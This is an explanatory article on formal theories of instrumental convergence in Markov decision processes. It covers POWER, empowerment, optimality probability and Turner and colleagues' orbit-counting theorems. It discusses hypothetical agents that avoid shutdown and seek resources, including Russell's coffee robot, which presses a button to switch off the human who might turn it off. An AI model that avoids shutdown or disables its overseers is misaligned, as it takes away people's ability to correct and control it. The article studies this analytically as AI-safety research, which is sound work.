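# What optimal policies tend to do across reward functions: the formal theory in Markov decision processes

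## The question, and the model used to study it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Survival and resources are the standard examples. A machine that makes paperclips and one that computes digits of pi both do better if they keep running and have plenty of energy. If the thesis is right, an observer who does not know an agent's goal can still say something about what the agent will probably do. Researchers have tried to make the thesis precise, mostly with the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. An MDP represents a goal as a list of numbers, so researchers can work out which lists favour which actions.

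### The informal thesis and its critics

The modern form of the argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is shut down, so any action that allows a shutdown scores very poorly against its goal. More space, time, energy and matter would also help it, as they would help with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) based the point about resources on the premises that most goals require them and that having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible.

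The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise the agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom offered this as a way to predict an agent's behavior when its designers' intentions are no guide, but he qualified it substantially. The argument for self-preservation requires a goal that extends into the future. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, and an agent that cannot gather resources easily may find that more of them are not worth the effort. Even where the thesis holds, it is not enough to predict which particular actions the agent will take.

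Both versions assume an agent that is good at achieving its goals. Omohundro defended this assumption with the expected utility theorem from economics. He argued that others can exploit an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some utility function, and that a self-improving machine would remove this weakness. Bostrom was less sure that the pressure to be coherent is general, since an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit its incoherence loses little by being somewhat incoherent. The mathematical work described below mostly makes the same assumption, because it starts with agents that choose optimally.

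Critics have long replied that the will to survive is an animal trait that people mistakenly attribute to machines. In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in the *Scientific American* article “Don’t Fear the Terminator”. They argued that intelligence and the survival instinct occur together in animals because natural selection produced both. In their view, AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

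Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in a Facebook thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He asked readers to imagine an MDP in which the only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the agent a survival instinct or a desire for power.

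LeCun answered that the reason for self-preservation disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguards out of the objective. Zador doubted that pressing the button was optimal at all, because humans might retaliate, and a robot powerful enough not to fear them would have gentler ways to protect its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the MDP as described. This leaves open how often real situations resemble that MDP. The disagreement continues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), where Geoffrey Hinton maintains that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will derive the goal of surviving. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that a person sent for coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources.

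### States, actions and rewards

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the present state and action. Any history that matters therefore has to be part of the state. A reward function completes the MDP by assigning a number to each state.

Suppose a robot has five states. It begins in Start, where it can move to Off or to Corridor. From Corridor it can move to Kitchen or to Lab. Off, Kitchen and Lab are terminal states, which means the robot stays there whatever it does. All these moves are certain, but in general an action may lead to any of several states, each with some probability.

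A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Only Start and Corridor offer a real choice, so there are four meaningfully different policies. They produce only three different futures from Start, because a robot that moves to Off never reaches Corridor.

Now add a reward function, R₁, which assigns 0.6 to Off, 1 to Kitchen, 0.2 to Lab and 0 to both Start and Corridor. At every time step the robot collects the reward of the state it is in, without end. A plain sum of these rewards would be infinite for all three futures. The usual remedy is a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. The value of a policy is the discounted total:

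V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the starting state, r₁ that of the next state, and so on. If chance plays a part, the value is the average of this total over what might happen. An optimal policy is one with the greatest value, and in a finite MDP at least one always exists.

With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes to Kitchen collects nothing for two steps and then 0.81 + 0.729 + …, a geometric series that sums to 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. A robot that goes to Off starts collecting one step earlier but receives only 0.6 each time, for a value of 0.9 × 0.6/0.1 = 5.4. A second reward function, R₂, swaps the two rewards, giving Off 1 and Kitchen 0.6.

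| Future from Start | Value under R₁ | Value under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Off for ever | 5.4 | 9 |
| Corridor, then Kitchen for ever | 8.1 | 4.86 |
| Corridor, then Lab for ever | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The optimal policy goes to Kitchen under R₁, but under R₂ it shuts the robot down at the first opportunity. The robot and the building are the same in both columns.

The discount rate can also change which policy is optimal. Under R₁ with γ = 0.5, Off is worth 0.6 and Kitchen only 0.5, because the extra step through Corridor halves the value of Kitchen's reward. The two are equal at γ = 0.6, and Kitchen is worth more when γ is higher.

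As γ approaches 1, the values grow without limit, but multiplying them by 1 − γ gives, in the limit, the average reward per time step. A completely patient agent ranks futures by this average. For the three futures under R₁, the averages are 0.6, 1 and 0.2. Corridor's reward, however large, doesn't affect them because the robot passes through only once.

A policy's value can also be calculated in a way that separates the environment from the goal. This method starts with a list of how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. With γ = 0.9, the Kitchen route amounts to 1 visit to Start, 0.9 of a visit to Corridor and 8.1 visits to Kitchen. Multiplying each entry by its state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), whose main theorems date from the 2021 version, uses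 these lists, known as visit distributions. The lists depend only on the environment, the policy and the discount rate, so one can hold them fixed and ask what happens as the rewards vary.

Giving an agent rewards along an endless path is one modeling choice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) instead uses finite decision trees, in which an agent can have any utility function over final outcomes.

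In the disagreement over coffee, LeCun's safeguards would change the reward function and Zador's retaliation would change the transition probabilities, so neither contradicts Russell's claim about the original MDP. Russell's "however small" holds if pressing the button takes no time, or in the limit of complete patience, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the coffee is one step away and gives a reward of 1 once, the human has a probability p of switching the agent off on the way, and pressing the button takes one safe step. Going straight for the coffee has value γ(1 − p), and pressing first has value γ², so pressing first is better only if γ is greater than 1 − p. For an agent with γ = 0.9, a 5 per cent risk of shutdown is too small to justify the delay.

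### From one reward function to many

Russell's example concerns a single reward function, so it cannot establish the claim Omohundro and Bostrom were making about many. Russell had said in a Vanity Fair interview, which LeCun quoted in the thread, that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its existence. Taken literally, that is false in an MDP, because R₂ is a valid reward function whose optimal policy is immediate shutdown. The claim may still be true of most goals.

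The question here is "for how many reward functions is this action optimal?" rather than "what is optimal for this reward function?" In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner complained that nobody in the 2019 thread had seen this. Turner thought the participants should have fixed an environment, stated their beliefs about the agent's objective, and then debated the probability that seeking power is optimal.

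In the robot's case the second question has an exact answer of a sort. Write r(Off) for the reward of Off, and likewise for the other states. Comparing the values of the three futures shows that moving to Corridor is optimal exactly when

(1 − γ) r(Corridor) + γ × the larger of r(Kitchen) and r(Lab) ≥ r(Off).

The reward of Start doesn't affect the choice, since the robot collects it either way. For a patient robot the first term vanishes, and Corridor is optimal unless Off has a higher reward than both Kitchen and Lab. This condition is a checkable version of the intuition about keeping options open. Off, Kitchen and Lab are all terminal states, and they differ only in that the robot can reach both Kitchen and Lab by choosing Corridor, so the result doesn't depend on any special property of shutdown.

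Counting reward functions cannot show that Corridor is optimal for more of them than Off is. Rewards can be any real numbers, so each is optimal for infinitely many reward functions, and the two sets of reward functions have the same cardinality.

A probability distribution over reward functions supplies the missing measure. Suppose the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), each uniform between 0 and 1. Each of the three terminal states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so Corridor is optimal for a patient robot with probability 2/3. A robot with γ = 0 considers only the next state's reward, so Corridor and Off are each optimal with probability 1/2. Turner and colleagues call this the action's optimality probability, and they pair it with POWER, which measures how well an agent can do from a state on average over goals.

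This probability depends on the distribution of rewards. If the rewards of Kitchen and Lab are instead drawn from between 0 and 1/2, and everything else about the patient robot's case stays the same, the probability that Corridor is optimal falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Half the time, the reward of Off exceeds 1/2 and is therefore the highest; in the other half, Off still has the highest reward one time in three. There is also no neutral distribution to use by default, because no uniform probability distribution over all the real numbers exists.

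Sometimes an observer does have grounds for a distribution. Turner and colleagues mention a system that will run in a known environment but whose exact reward is uncertain, perhaps because designers have added bonuses to speed up learning or encourage exploration. They also mention a future agent whose details nobody yet knows. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), credences, or degrees of belief, over possible reward functions induce a credence that a given act is optimal. The prediction is only as good as those credences. An observer who was sure of R₂ would rightly predict shutdown, whatever the uniform distribution implies.

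The alternative is to count reward functions without assigning them probabilities. The three rewards 1, 0.6 and 0.2 can be assigned to Off, Kitchen and Lab in six ways. If Start and Corridor have reward 0 and γ = 0.9, moving to Off is optimal in the two assignments that give Off the reward of 1, and moving to Corridor is optimal in the other four. The 2021 theorems generalise this kind of count by reassigning the rewards of all the states. This avoids estimating how likely any reward function is, but it gives every reassignment the same weight, and designers do not choose reward functions by reassigning rewards among states.

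## First formal measures of power, 2005 to 2020

A patient robot at Start usually does better by entering Corridor, because Corridor leads to two terminal states. Counting terminal states works in a building this small, but it doesn't cover agents that can move in circles or whose actions sometimes fail. Between 2005 and 2020, researchers proposed more general measures of how much an agent can do from a given state.

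### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what its own sensors later register. They defined it as the channel capacity between the agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is a term from information theory for the most information that a sender can get through a noisy line to a receiver.

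Calculating empowerment starts with an agent that picks its next n actions at random, for a fixed n, according to some probability distribution. An observer who sees only the sensor reading after those n steps can infer something about which actions the agent picked, and the mutual information between the actions and the reading measures how much, in bits. The n-step empowerment of a state is the largest mutual information that any distribution gives.

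If every move has a certain outcome and the sensors identify every state, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps, as Salge, Glackin and Polani noted in a 2014 introduction to the subject. From Start, the robot can be in two places after one step and three after two, so its empowerment is 1 bit over one step and about 1.58 bits over two. Corridor has 1 bit at every horizon and Off has none. Noise lowers empowerment. If each of two actions leads to the other's destination one time in ten, one-step empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53, and if each leads to either place with equal chance, it falls to zero.

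Researchers have mostly used empowerment as an objective for agents that have no other goal. For example, a controller that maximises it can balance a pole on a moving cart with no reward for balancing. Such an agent keeps its options open because its designers made that its objective. Instrumental convergence concerns agents with other goals, so a measure of power used to study it has to track how well an agent could achieve many different goals. Turner and colleagues describe several cases where empowerment fails to do that.

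One difficulty with empowerment is that its definition doesn't specify the horizon n. Suppose a robot at a Hub must move to one of two rooms, then return to Hub on the next step, and so on. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, so Hub has 1 bit of empowerment. After an even number it can only be at Hub, so the empowerment is 0 bits. The value keeps alternating as n grows, so it has no limit as n goes to infinity. An agent's discount rate would provide a natural way to weight the near and distant future, but empowerment doesn't use one.

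A discounted sum of empowerment over all horizons would solve that problem, but it would still measure each time step separately and ignore which states an agent can visit in a single journey. Suppose a robot enters a building, passes through one of two middle rooms and then stays in one of two end rooms. In one version of the building, each middle room opens only onto the end room on its side, and in another, both middle rooms open onto both end rooms. In either version, the robot could be in either of two rooms after any given number of steps, so the entrance has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. But if the rewards are in the left middle room and the right end room, only a robot in the second version can collect both.

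Turner and colleagues accepted that a modified version of empowerment could handle such cases, perhaps by measuring information about whole trajectories instead of single readings, but they preferred to start from the values agents can obtain.

### A model with resources built in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, approached the matter through resources. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At each time step, the agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions. The actions available to it in a region depend on the resources it has allocated there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Halting is always available and uses no resources.

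The model defines "resource" very broadly, to include energy, matter and even technology, which can be represented as an item that unlocks certain actions. The agent's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the final state of each region. Unlike the robot, the agent receives no reward along the way, so it picks the feasible plan whose final state has the highest utility.

The theorems are about regions that the agent cares about little or not at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it brings in no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns everything put into it and brings in something new at least once. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that starts with no resources. They illustrate a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. The formal definition is stricter than this example, because every action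 in the series has to return all the resources put into it.

If an agent is indifferent to a region that contains a free lunch, at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. Adding the free lunch to any optimal plan that leaves the region alone gives a plan that is just as good, because the rest of the plan still works and the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region. This shows only that the agent can take the resources and still act optimally. A stronger theorem shows that every optimal plan takes them if they make possible a strictly better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them.

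The strongest version of the theorem allows the agent to care about the region. Suppose an agent can achieve a utility of 10 in the rest of the universe without timber from a forest, and 14 with it. The state of the forest makes a difference of at most 3. A plan to leave the forest alone is worth at most 10 plus the forest's best possible utility. A plan to fell it is worth at least 14 plus the forest's worst possible utility. Since the worst is at most 3 below the best, felling is worth at least 11 plus the best. Felling is therefore better, provided it meets the conditions for a cheap lunch and does not tie up resources needed elsewhere. If the state of the forest could make a difference of 5, the theorem would no longer apply.

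Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worked through a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into X, and it can use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. If it gives a region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip to 1s, it burns all the region's cells except at most one. If it gives the region some weight, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns the others or flips them to 1s. Either way, it changes the region. They used this result to dispute the suggestion that powerful machines would ignore humanity, and argued that such a machine would trade with people only while it gained more from trading than from seizing their resources.

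The authors wrote that the mathematics isn't difficult, and that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, describes the work as being about strategies that tend to be useful "for most possible ends". But the paper's result is that an agent takes resources if they would help it enough, and no theorem in the paper measures what share of ends meets that condition.

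In the model, extra resources also can't hurt the agent, since it can always leave them unallocated. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post explaining his own theory, Turner called the reliance on resources a big assumption and asked why an agent's utility should depend on them at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could represent death only by adding states in which the agent's actions stop having any effect, and they called such devices somewhat ad hoc. An MDP needs no special category for resources or survival, so whether money or staying switched on is useful has to follow from the transitions.

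### Visit distributions and optimality probability

The paper that became *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* first appeared in December 2019 under the title *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. Its mathematics starts from visit distributions, the lists of discounted visits introduced above. For a policy π that starts in state s, the entry for state x is

f(x) = P(in x now) + γ P(in x after 1 step) + γ² P(in x after 2 steps) + …

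The entries in the list always add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9. The list and the rewards together determine a policy's value, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing one list from the set available at s.

Some lists are never worth choosing. Imagine two rooms, A and B, with an agent in A that can stay put or move to the other room at every step. It has three possible policies, and for γ = 0.9 they give these discounted visits:

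| Policy | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay there | 1 | 9 |
| Go back and forth | 5.26 | 4.74 |

If A has the higher reward, staying there is best, and if B does, moving there and staying is best. The list for going back and forth is a weighted average of the other two, so it can tie with them when the rewards are equal but can never beat them both. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated. A non-dominated one is the unique best choice for at least one reward function. This is true whenever it visits some state more than every alternative does, because it is then the unique best choice for a reward function that gives reward only in that state. All three of the robot's futures from Start meet this condition.

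When rewards come from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero, so dominated visit distributions can be ignored. The remaining visit distributions divide the space of reward functions into regions, each containing the reward functions for which one visit distribution is best. A visit distribution's optimality probability is the probability that a randomly drawn reward function falls in its region. An action's optimality probability is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it.

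We can now calculate the optimality probability of Corridor for the robot at every discount rate. By the condition given earlier, Corridor is optimal when (1 − γ) r(Corridor) plus γ times the larger of r(Kitchen) and r(Lab) is at least r(Off). When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that r(Off) is below a number in that range equals that number, so the probability that Corridor is optimal is the average of the sum. The average of r(Corridor) is 1/2, and the average of the larger of two uniform rewards is 2/3. The optimality probability of Corridor is therefore (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6, which rises steadily with γ between the two extremes found earlier.

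### POWER

Optimality probability concerns choices. POWER concerns states, and it is meant to capture the ability to achieve goals in general. For a reward function R, the value V*(s) of an optimal policy from s shows how well an agent can do at that one goal. Averaging over a distribution of reward functions gives

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E stands for the average over reward functions. The agent learns its goal first and then picks the best policy for it, so the average is over the best results for different goals, not over the results of a single compromise policy.

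The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent in s collects that reward whatever it does next, so the reward reflects no control over the future. The remaining rewards start one step later and share a factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. Multiplying by 1 − γ, as before, turns the discounted total into an average per step, which keeps the result within the range of the rewards. The formula isn't defined directly at γ = 0 or γ = 1, so Turner and colleagues use its limits there.

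If a terminal state has reward r, its value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives back r. Under uniform rewards the average of r is 1/2, so Off has POWER 1/2. An agent with no choices therefore has POWER equal to the average reward, not zero. Only differences in POWER are informative, and POWER depends on the distribution of rewards.

Having more options raises POWER. The largest of n independent uniform draws is below x with probability xⁿ, so its average is n/(n + 1). Corridor offers a permanent choice between Kitchen and Lab, so its POWER is 2/3. From Start, a completely patient robot can choose among three terminal states, which gives 3/4. In an environment with N states, the maximum POWER is N/(N + 1), which a state has when the agent can reach every state from it in one step and stay there.

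Delaying a choice lowers a state's POWER. Suppose one path leads straight to a choice between two terminal states, and another leads first through an empty room and then to a choice among three. The state at the start of the direct path has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate γ. The state at the start of the slower path has POWER (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, because its first step offers no choice. The slower path therefore has more POWER only if γ is greater than 2/3. Turner compared this to two roommates, one of whom picks today's ice cream shop while the other decides where they will live next year, and said that who has more power depends on how much one cares about next year.

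An action seeks more POWER than another if the average POWER of the states it leads to is higher. The definition compares two actions at a particular discount rate, so the theory doesn't classify agents as power-seeking or not. For example, a thief who steals a fortune and then burns it gains POWER with the first action and loses it with the second.

The 2021 version of the paper illustrates POWER with a small environment in which an agent can go left, go right or shut down. The following layout gives the same three values. Shutdown is terminal. The left side has two states, Left and Alcove. The agent can stay in Left or step into Alcove, but it must return from Alcove to Left at the next step. The right side also has two states, Right and Porch, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

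Shutdown has POWER 1/2, like Off. An agent in Right can move to the better of its two states and remain there, so it receives the larger of two rewards at every step, and Right has POWER 2/3. For Left there are two cases. If Left has a higher reward than Alcove, the agent stays, and if not, it goes back and forth. In both cases it receives the larger of the two rewards on the first step, Left's own reward on the second, the larger again on the third, and so on. The averages are 2/3 and 1/2 in turn, and weighting them by the discount rate gives

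POWER(Left, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| State | Empowerment, any horizon | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | 1 bit | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Right | 1 bit | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Empowerment is the same for Left and Right because the agent can be in either of two states after any number of steps. It doesn't reflect that the agent can't stay in Alcove on the left, which matters to a patient agent but not to one that looks only one step ahead. The Hub whose empowerment alternated between 1 bit and 0 has the same POWER as Left, which tends to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. POWER also differs between the two buildings with middle and end rooms. At γ = 0.5, the entrance has POWER of about 0.62 where each middle room opens onto one end room, and 0.67 where the agent can choose the two rooms independently.

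### Agents that cannot find the optimal policy

POWER assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so under POWER a person buying a ticket has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore defined a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would use. A function assigns a policy to each reward function and discount rate, informally the best policy the agent knows, and the variant averages what these policies achieve across reward functions.

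Their example has five terminal states and a very large number of actions. Half the actions at the start lead to a left junction and half to a right junction. At the left junction, half the actions lead to terminal state 1 and half to terminal state 2. At the right junction, one action leads to state 3, one to state 4, and the rest to state 5. An agent that explores at random soon learns how to reach states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to 3 and 4.

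With uniform rewards and complete patience, the variant gives the start state a value of 1/2 at first, because the agent knows nothing and acts at random whatever its goal. The value rises to 3/4 once the agent can find three of the terminal states and pick the best of them, and to 5/6 once it knows the whole environment and can pick the best of all five. The environment stays the same throughout, so the whole gain comes from learning.

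Which junction gives the agent more power also depends on what the agent knows. If it knows the whole environment, the right junction gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, because it leads to three terminal states and the left leads to two. If it knows only states 1, 2 and 5, it has two options on the left and one on the right, so the left junction gives more power, 2/3 compared with 1/2. A prediction based on ordinary POWER could therefore favor the wrong junction for an agent of limited ability. The variant avoids this error, but using it requires knowing which policy the agent would follow for each goal.

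### What the 2019 preprint proved

The early versions covered finite, deterministic environments and drew each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution between 0 and 1. Under those conditions, Turner and colleagues proved that some state reachable from a state s has one action more likely to be optimal than another exactly when the optimality probability of one of s's visit distributions changes with the discount rate γ. When γ = 0, only the next state's reward matters, so every next state is equally likely to be the best choice. The robot's 1/2 + γ/6 fits this pattern.

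The most useful result for predicting behaviour concerned terminal states, or more generally states where the agent can stay for ever. If all the non-dominated futures end in such states, the argument that gave Corridor a probability of 2/3 holds for any number of them. For a completely patient agent, the probability that an optimal policy ends up in a given group of these states is the group's share of the total. For example, in one Tic-Tac-Toe position, with an opponent whose replies are fixed, five moves end the game at once and a sixth leads to five further endings. Each final board has its own random reward, unrelated to winning, so the sixth move is optimal with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10.

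Turner and colleagues applied the same count to a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, in which the agent can remain in any of eleven states. If one of those states represents shutdown, a completely patient agent avoids it for 10/11 of reward functions. Such fractions depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the robot's Off state were split into two terminal states, one with the lights on and one with them off, and the robot could choose between them, the probability that Corridor is optimal for a patient robot would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

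The first version also contained a more ambitious theorem that linked POWER to what agents do. It split a state's POWER into contributions from sets of futures available from that state. A set's contribution is the probability that it contains the optimal future, multiplied by the average reward per step when it does. With uniform rewards, if one set contributes more than 2K times as much POWER as another, for some K above 1, it is more than K times as likely to contain the optimal future. The factor of 2 arises because this average reward lies between 1/2 and 1. Turner concluded from this that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources and avoid deactivation, and even that most optimal farsighted policies in the real world would be malign.

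Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy saw that the theorem could not support this. For a patient robot at Start, Kitchen contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 of a unit of POWER, where 1/3 is the probability that Kitchen is optimal. Calculating the contribution requires already knowing that probability, so the contribution can't be used to predict it. Turner agreed within weeks. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he called the relationship "a bit tautological", said that none of the proofs was known to be wrong, and withdrew the broader interpretation. He also gave a case in which the option with less POWER is optimal for most goals, which rules out any general theorem that agents go to the states with the most POWER.

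Shah became a co-author, and a revised version of the preprint relied on counting terminal states instead. The forum post was also retitled, with "often" replacing "provably" in the claim that seeking power is instrumentally convergent. In a review of the post a year later, Turner acknowledged that he had claimed too much. By then he had extended the theory to stochastic environments and replaced the general claim with sufficient conditions.

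John Wentworth, another reviewer of the post, criticized the model itself. A state in an MDP describes the whole world at once and has no internal parts, so it is hard to define a resource or to say that two agents are competing for one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had put both parts and resources into their model by hand. Turner's theory has neither, so Wentworth thought it gave too little insight into which features of a world make some means useful for so many ends, and Turner agreed.

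All these results depended on IID rewards, which Turner did not expect realistic tasks to have. According to the preprint, little of interest could be proved without identical distributions across states, because a tailored distribution can make any part of an environment look instrumentally convergent. The 2021 version removed the assumption by comparing each reward distribution with its orbit, the set of distributions that result from reassigning its rewards among the states.

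## How the 2021 theorems count reward functions

POWER depends on which goals an observer thinks likely, and some distributions reverse the expected ranking of states. If the observer is certain that the agent receives reward only in Shutdown, Shutdown has the highest possible POWER, because an agent there collects the full reward at every step. So even a state with many more options does not have more POWER than Shutdown under every distribution. The same limit applies to optimality probability, because moving to Shutdown is certain to be optimal when reward comes only from Shutdown.

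Turner and colleagues therefore make a different kind of claim in the 2021 version of the paper, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. That claim is about how many reassignments of the same rewards favour each option.

### Permutations, orbits and copies

As an example, take the environment with Left, Alcove, Right, Porch and Shutdown, and add a starting state, Fork. From Fork, the agent moves to Left, Right or Shutdown and never returns. As before, it can stay in Left but must leave Alcove after one step, and it can stay in Right or Porch or move between them.

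A permutation φ of these six states sends each state to a state, with no two going to the same one. Applying φ to a reward function R gives the reward function φR, in which the state φ(x) has the reward that x had under R. The orbit of R is the set of all reward functions that permutations can make from it, and every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. If R gives the six states six different rewards, its orbit has 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 members. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of six, one that gives 1 to two states and 0 to the rest has an orbit of 15, and one that gives every state the same reward has an orbit of one.

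Distributions have orbits too. In the earlier case, rewards for Kitchen and Lab were drawn from between 0 and 1/2 and rewards for the other states from between 0 and 1, which made Off more likely to be optimal than Corridor for a patient robot. The orbit of that distribution contains ten distributions, one for each pair of states that can have the narrower range. In the other nine, Corridor is more likely to be optimal than Off. For example, if Kitchen and Start have the narrower range, Corridor is optimal with probability 13/24.

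An involution is a permutation that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the others where they are, so applying it twice changes nothing. The relevant involution in the left-right environment swaps Left with Right and Alcove with Porch, and leaves Fork and Shutdown where they are.

This swap can also relabel visit distributions. An agent in Left has two possible futures, staying there or going back and forth to Alcove. Relabelling turns these into staying in Right and going back and forth to Porch, both possible from Right. In the paper's terms, one set contains a copy of another if an involution turns the second set into some or all of the first. The set of visit distributions at Right therefore contains a copy of the set at Left. An agent in Right also has a third possible future, moving to Porch and staying there. This has no counterpart at Left, because the agent can't stay in Alcove.

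### The pairing argument

Here, a reward function favours one state over another if an agent that optimises it can get more value from the first state. The central step of the 2021 proofs pairs each reward function that favours the state with fewer options with a different one that favours the state with more.

Suppose that the visit distributions at s contain a copy of those at s′, through an involution φ. Relabelling the states and the rewards together doesn't change any totals. If a policy from s′ makes three visits to x, its copy from s makes three visits to φ(x), and φR gives φ(x) the reward that R gives to x. The copy therefore earns under φR exactly what the original earns under R. Since s offers a copy of everything that s′ offers, and perhaps more,

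V*(s) under φR ≥ V*(s′) under R.

This is true for every reward function, so φR can take the place of R. Applying φ twice brings back R, which gives

V*(s) under R ≥ V*(s′) under φR.

Now suppose that R favours s′, so that V*(s′) is greater than V*(s) under R. The three inequalities join up:

V*(s) under φR ≥ V*(s′) under R > V*(s) under R ≥ V*(s′) under φR.

The two ends of the chain show that φR favours s. No two reward functions have the same partner, because applying φ to the partner recovers the original. Within an orbit, each reward function that favours s′ therefore has its own partner that favours s, so at least as many favour s as favour s′.

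For example, let R give 0.8 to Left, 1 to Alcove, 0.2 to Right, 0.6 to Porch, 0.85 to Shutdown and 0 to Fork, and let γ = 0.9. From Left, the best policy is to alternate between Left and Alcove, which is worth (0.8 + 0.9 × 1)/(1 − 0.81) = 8.95. From Right, the best policy is to move to Porch and stay, which is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6/0.1 = 5.6. So R favours Left. After the swap, Right has 0.8, Porch 1, Left 0.2 and Alcove 0.6.

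| Reward function | Value from Left | Value from Right | Value from Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 8.95 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| φR | 3.89 | 9.8 | 8.5 |

The chain is 9.8 ≥ 8.95 > 5.6 ≥ 3.89. Under φR, an agent in Right could get 8.95 by going back and forth as in the old policy, but it does better by staying in Porch. For an agent in Left, the better reward is now in Alcove, where it can spend only every other step.

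The argument needs φ to be an involution. A counterexample without this condition has three rooms, X, Y and Z, and an agent with no choices that always moves from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X. Rotating the labels turns the future from X into the future from Y, but it takes three rotations to restore the original labels, so the step that brought back R fails. The conclusion also fails when we compare the reward the agent can expect from X and from Y, leaving out the present room's reward as POWER does. If one room has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, Y is better than X for two of the three assignments, because the agent reaches Z and X sooner from Y. If two rooms have a reward of 1, X is better for two of the three, so neither room is favored in every orbit.

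### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues use the pairing to define an inequality that holds "for most" distributions. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on a distribution D of reward functions, such as the POWER of two states. Then f₁ ≥most f₂ means that, for every D in the class under discussion,

the number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) ≥ the number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′).

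They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit that the first option wins or ties. A single reward function counts as a distribution that gives it probability 1, so the definition covers both single reward functions and distributions over them.

"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary English. The table below counts the 15 reward functions that give 1 to two of the six states and 0 to the others, at γ = 0.9. Each row compares the POWER of two states.

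| Comparison | First state ahead | Second state ahead | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and Left | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Left and Shutdown | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Right and Shutdown | 7 | 3 | 5 |

In each row, 7 of the 15 reward functions favour the first state, which is more than favour the second but less than half. The definition guarantees that the first state does at least as well as the second in at least half of every orbit. Here it does so in 10, 11 and 12 cases. Two states can also be favoured equally often. Among the six reward functions that give 1 to a single state, two favour Right, two favour Left, and the two that reward Fork or Shutdown favour neither.

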